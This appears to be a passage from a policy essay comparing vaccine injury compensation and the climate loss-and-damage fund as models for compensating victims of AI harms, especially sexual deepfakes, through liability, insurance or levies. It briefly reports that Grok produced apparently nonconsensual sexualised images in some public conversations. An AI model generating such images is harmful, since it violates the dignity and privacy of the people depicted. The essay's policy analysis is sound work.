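In 1986 Congress feared that lawsuits would drive manufacturers out of the vaccine business and cause shortages, so it restricted the lawsuits and set up a compensation programme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), the programme covers 16 vaccines. Anyone who wants more than $1,000 for an injury from one of these vaccines must apply to the programme before suing the manufacturer.

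A vaccine tax funds the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. The tax is 75 cents per dose for each disease prevented, so a combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella brings in $2.25 (Rizek, 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*).

Applicants don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. If a condition is on an official list and began within a set period after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. CBS News gives the example of chronic arthritis that develops 7 to 42 days after a rubella vaccination. For any other condition, the applicant must present a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and plausible timing. Even proving this is much easier than winning an ordinary lawsuit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury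 Compensation Program* (2026).

By August 2026, the programme had found 13,310 claims eligible for compensation, dismissed 13,360 and paid out about $5.6 billion, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the health agency that helps run it. About 60% of compensation came from settlements in which the government hadn't concluded that the vaccine was to blame. The programme also pays reasonable legal fees, even for many claims that fail, and lawyers may not charge their clients anything more. This makes it easier for people without money to apply, but lawyers received about 31% of the money paid out in the 2025 fiscal year.

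Congress wanted decisions within 240 days, but they generally take two to three years. More than 3,400 claims were pending in September 2025, and the law allows only eight "special masters", the court officers who decide them. Some families have waited much longer. Insurance Journal (2014) describes a boy, Jeffrey, whose seizures were so dangerous that his mother wouldn't leave him alone. His family waited eight years for a ruling that he was entitled to $7 million in cash and future care, and another three for a cheque. "We didn't expect the government to attack us," his mother said. According to Rizek's presentation, the programme is still faster than other injury litigation, but that is probably little comfort to people who need care now.

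Applicants who have waited 240 days without a decision can also withdraw and sue the manufacturer. One lawyer withdrew about 320 claims so that clients could sue Merck over its vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer.

The programme pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering, and pays the same amount for a death. It could afford to pay more, because its trust fund held $4.7 billion in November 2025, enough for almost 23 years of payments at the 2025 rate.

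The vaccine tax gives manufacturers little reason to make their products safer, because it is the same whether a vaccine injures one person in a million or ten. Most of the pressure to improve safety therefore has to come from regulators. The product involved is easier to identify with vaccines than with image tools. Medical records show who received which vaccine and when, but a girl may never learn which app made a picture of her.

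### What climate policy added

Climate policy has had to deal with harm that adaptation can't prevent. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, distinguishes two kinds of limit to adaptation. At a *soft* limit, a solution exists but people can't get it, perhaps because they can't afford it. At a *hard* limit, nothing would prevent the damage. A school without a counsellor has reached a soft limit. A girl whose classmates have all seen a fake nude of her has reached a hard one, because they can't unsee it.

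The panel also warns of *maladaptation*, in which a protective measure leaves people more exposed to harm. For example, a sea wall can protect one village and worsen erosion farther along the coast. Something similar happens if a bank blocks one kind of payment and fraudsters switch to one with no right to a refund.

In 2022 governments agreed to create a fund for developing countries that suffer climate damage. *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*, a page from the UN climate body (UNFCCC), says the fund covers both economic and non-economic loss. allAfrica's *Who Qualifies for Loss and Damage Funding?* (2026) says non-economic loss can include lives and cultural heritage, and argues that national borders are a poor guide to who should qualify. A fund that pays governments may not reach the people who lost most.

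The loss and damage fund has so far had little money to give. By May 2026, 27 contributors had pledged $822 million and paid in $456 million, according to the Loss and Damage Collaboration's *From plans to action*. Palmuu's *Loss & Damage Fund* (2026) reported that by July the fund had $474 million available and requests for $2.8 billion. That month, ActionAid USA complained in *Starved for Resources* (2026) that the fund had "still not disbursed a single cent" to affected communities.

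After floods devastated parts of Nepal in August, the country asked for $20 million in loss-and-damage funding. Carbon Brief's *Nepal’s $20m ‘loss-and-damage’ claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026) implies that the floods cost almost $3 billion in total. The climate loss and damage fund's board provisionally set aside $21.6 million for a trial of emergency requests, but disaster-hit countries were still waiting for support at the end of November, according to SEJ's *Climate Loss And Damage Fund Exists, But The Money Doesn't* (2026).

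The climate fund's main problem is that all contributions are voluntary (Climate Funds Update, 2026). The first formal round of refilling it will start in 2027 at the earliest (Climate Funds Update, 2026). Developing countries argue that rich countries have a legal duty to pay. Hong (2026) reports in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* that rich countries resisted stronger language on contributions at the UN talks in November, and that the final text dropped all mention of "adequate and predictable" resources. The vaccine fund has billions to spare because the law taxes every dose. If an AI victims' fund relied on voluntary contributions from companies, its finances would probably look more like the climate fund's.

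### Liability, insurance and levies for AI

Most proposals for making AI companies pay rely on lawsuits. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had caused their harm. Consumer groups supported it, and many technology companies thought it unnecessary. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, the German politician steering it through the European Parliament, objected to the withdrawal.

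Victims in the EU will have to rely more on a revised product liability directive, which is due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and courts can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof too difficult. But it exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a business. It covers medically recognised psychological harm but not an invasion of privacy alone, so a girl with diagnosed depression might have a claim, while a woman who was humiliated but not ill would not. Either would also have to persuade a court that a nudifier is defective even though it works as advertised.

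American senators have proposed both increasing and reducing AI developers' liability. In September 2025 Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers over defective products. A few months earlier, Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish certain information about the tools. This protection resembles the one vaccine manufacturers have, but without the compensation fund.

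People who sue an AI company may recover little if it goes bankrupt. The law professor Gabriel Weil has therefore proposed that AI developers should carry mandatory liability insurance. An insurer could also charge careless companies more, as car insurers do with bad drivers. But finding insurers willing to take the risk is difficult. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies.

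A levy on AI companies wouldn't require victims to sue. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a "token tax" that might take 3% of AI companies' revenue to help people who lose out economically from AI. He acknowledged that the tax would be against Anthropic's financial interest. The same tax could also pay for a victims' fund.

The table compares these approaches with the two precedents, using sexual deepfakes as the example of AI harm.

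| Instrument | Identifying victims | Showing cause | What money can repair | Who pays | Motive to prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine programme | Medical records | Presumed for listed injuries | Care costs and lost pay | Manufacturers, and buyers if prices rise | Weakened by a flat tax and limits on lawsuits |
| Climate fund | Governments apply for their people | Hard to trace a disaster to one polluter | Homes and livelihoods, but not lives | Countries that volunteer | Little, since payments don't depend on emissions |
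| AI liability | Victims come forward and sue | Hard if they don't know which tool made the picture | Therapy and lost pay | The company | Strong, if victims can win |
| Compulsory insurance | As for liability | As for liability | As for liability, even if the company is bankrupt | The insurer, from companies' premiums | Strong only if careless companies pay more |
| AI levy and victims' fund | Victims apply | Rules can presume it | Therapy, lost pay and professional help with removal | AI companies and their customers | Weak if the levy is flat |

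The presumption of cause is the part of vaccine injury compensation that would carry over best to AI harms. A fund could accept that a deepfake caused a girl's distress if the picture clearly showed her, people she knew had seen it, and she began therapy within a year. The fund would pay some people whose distress had another cause, but the girl wouldn't have to identify the app that made the picture or prove which classmate had hurt her most.

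The United States already does something similar for victims of child sexual abuse images. Under a 2018 law, a victim whose images have been traded can choose a one-time payment of $35,000, adjusted for inflation, without proving how much harm each viewer did. Charges on convicted offenders help fund these payments.

The flat tax would work badly for AI. The vaccine programme compensates about one person for every million doses, so 75 cents is plenty. Fontana and colleagues counted an apparently nonconsensual sexualised image in about 3% of Grok's public image conversations. If each of those images did $1,000 of harm, a levy to cover it would have to be $30 per image conversation. Hardly any user would pay that, so xAI would have a strong reason to refuse requests for such images. If a flat levy spread the same bill across the industry, xAI would have much less reason to change, and more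 careful companies would pay for its mistakes.

A compensation fund paid for by a levy suits general image tools better than nudifiers. Vaccines protect almost everyone, so it is fair for everyone to help the few they injure. Nudifiers have no comparable benefit, so a levy on them could look like a fee for permission to abuse people. Victims should not have to give up their right to sue in return for money from the fund. Congress restricted lawsuits over vaccines because it feared shortages, but a shortage of image tools is unlikely.
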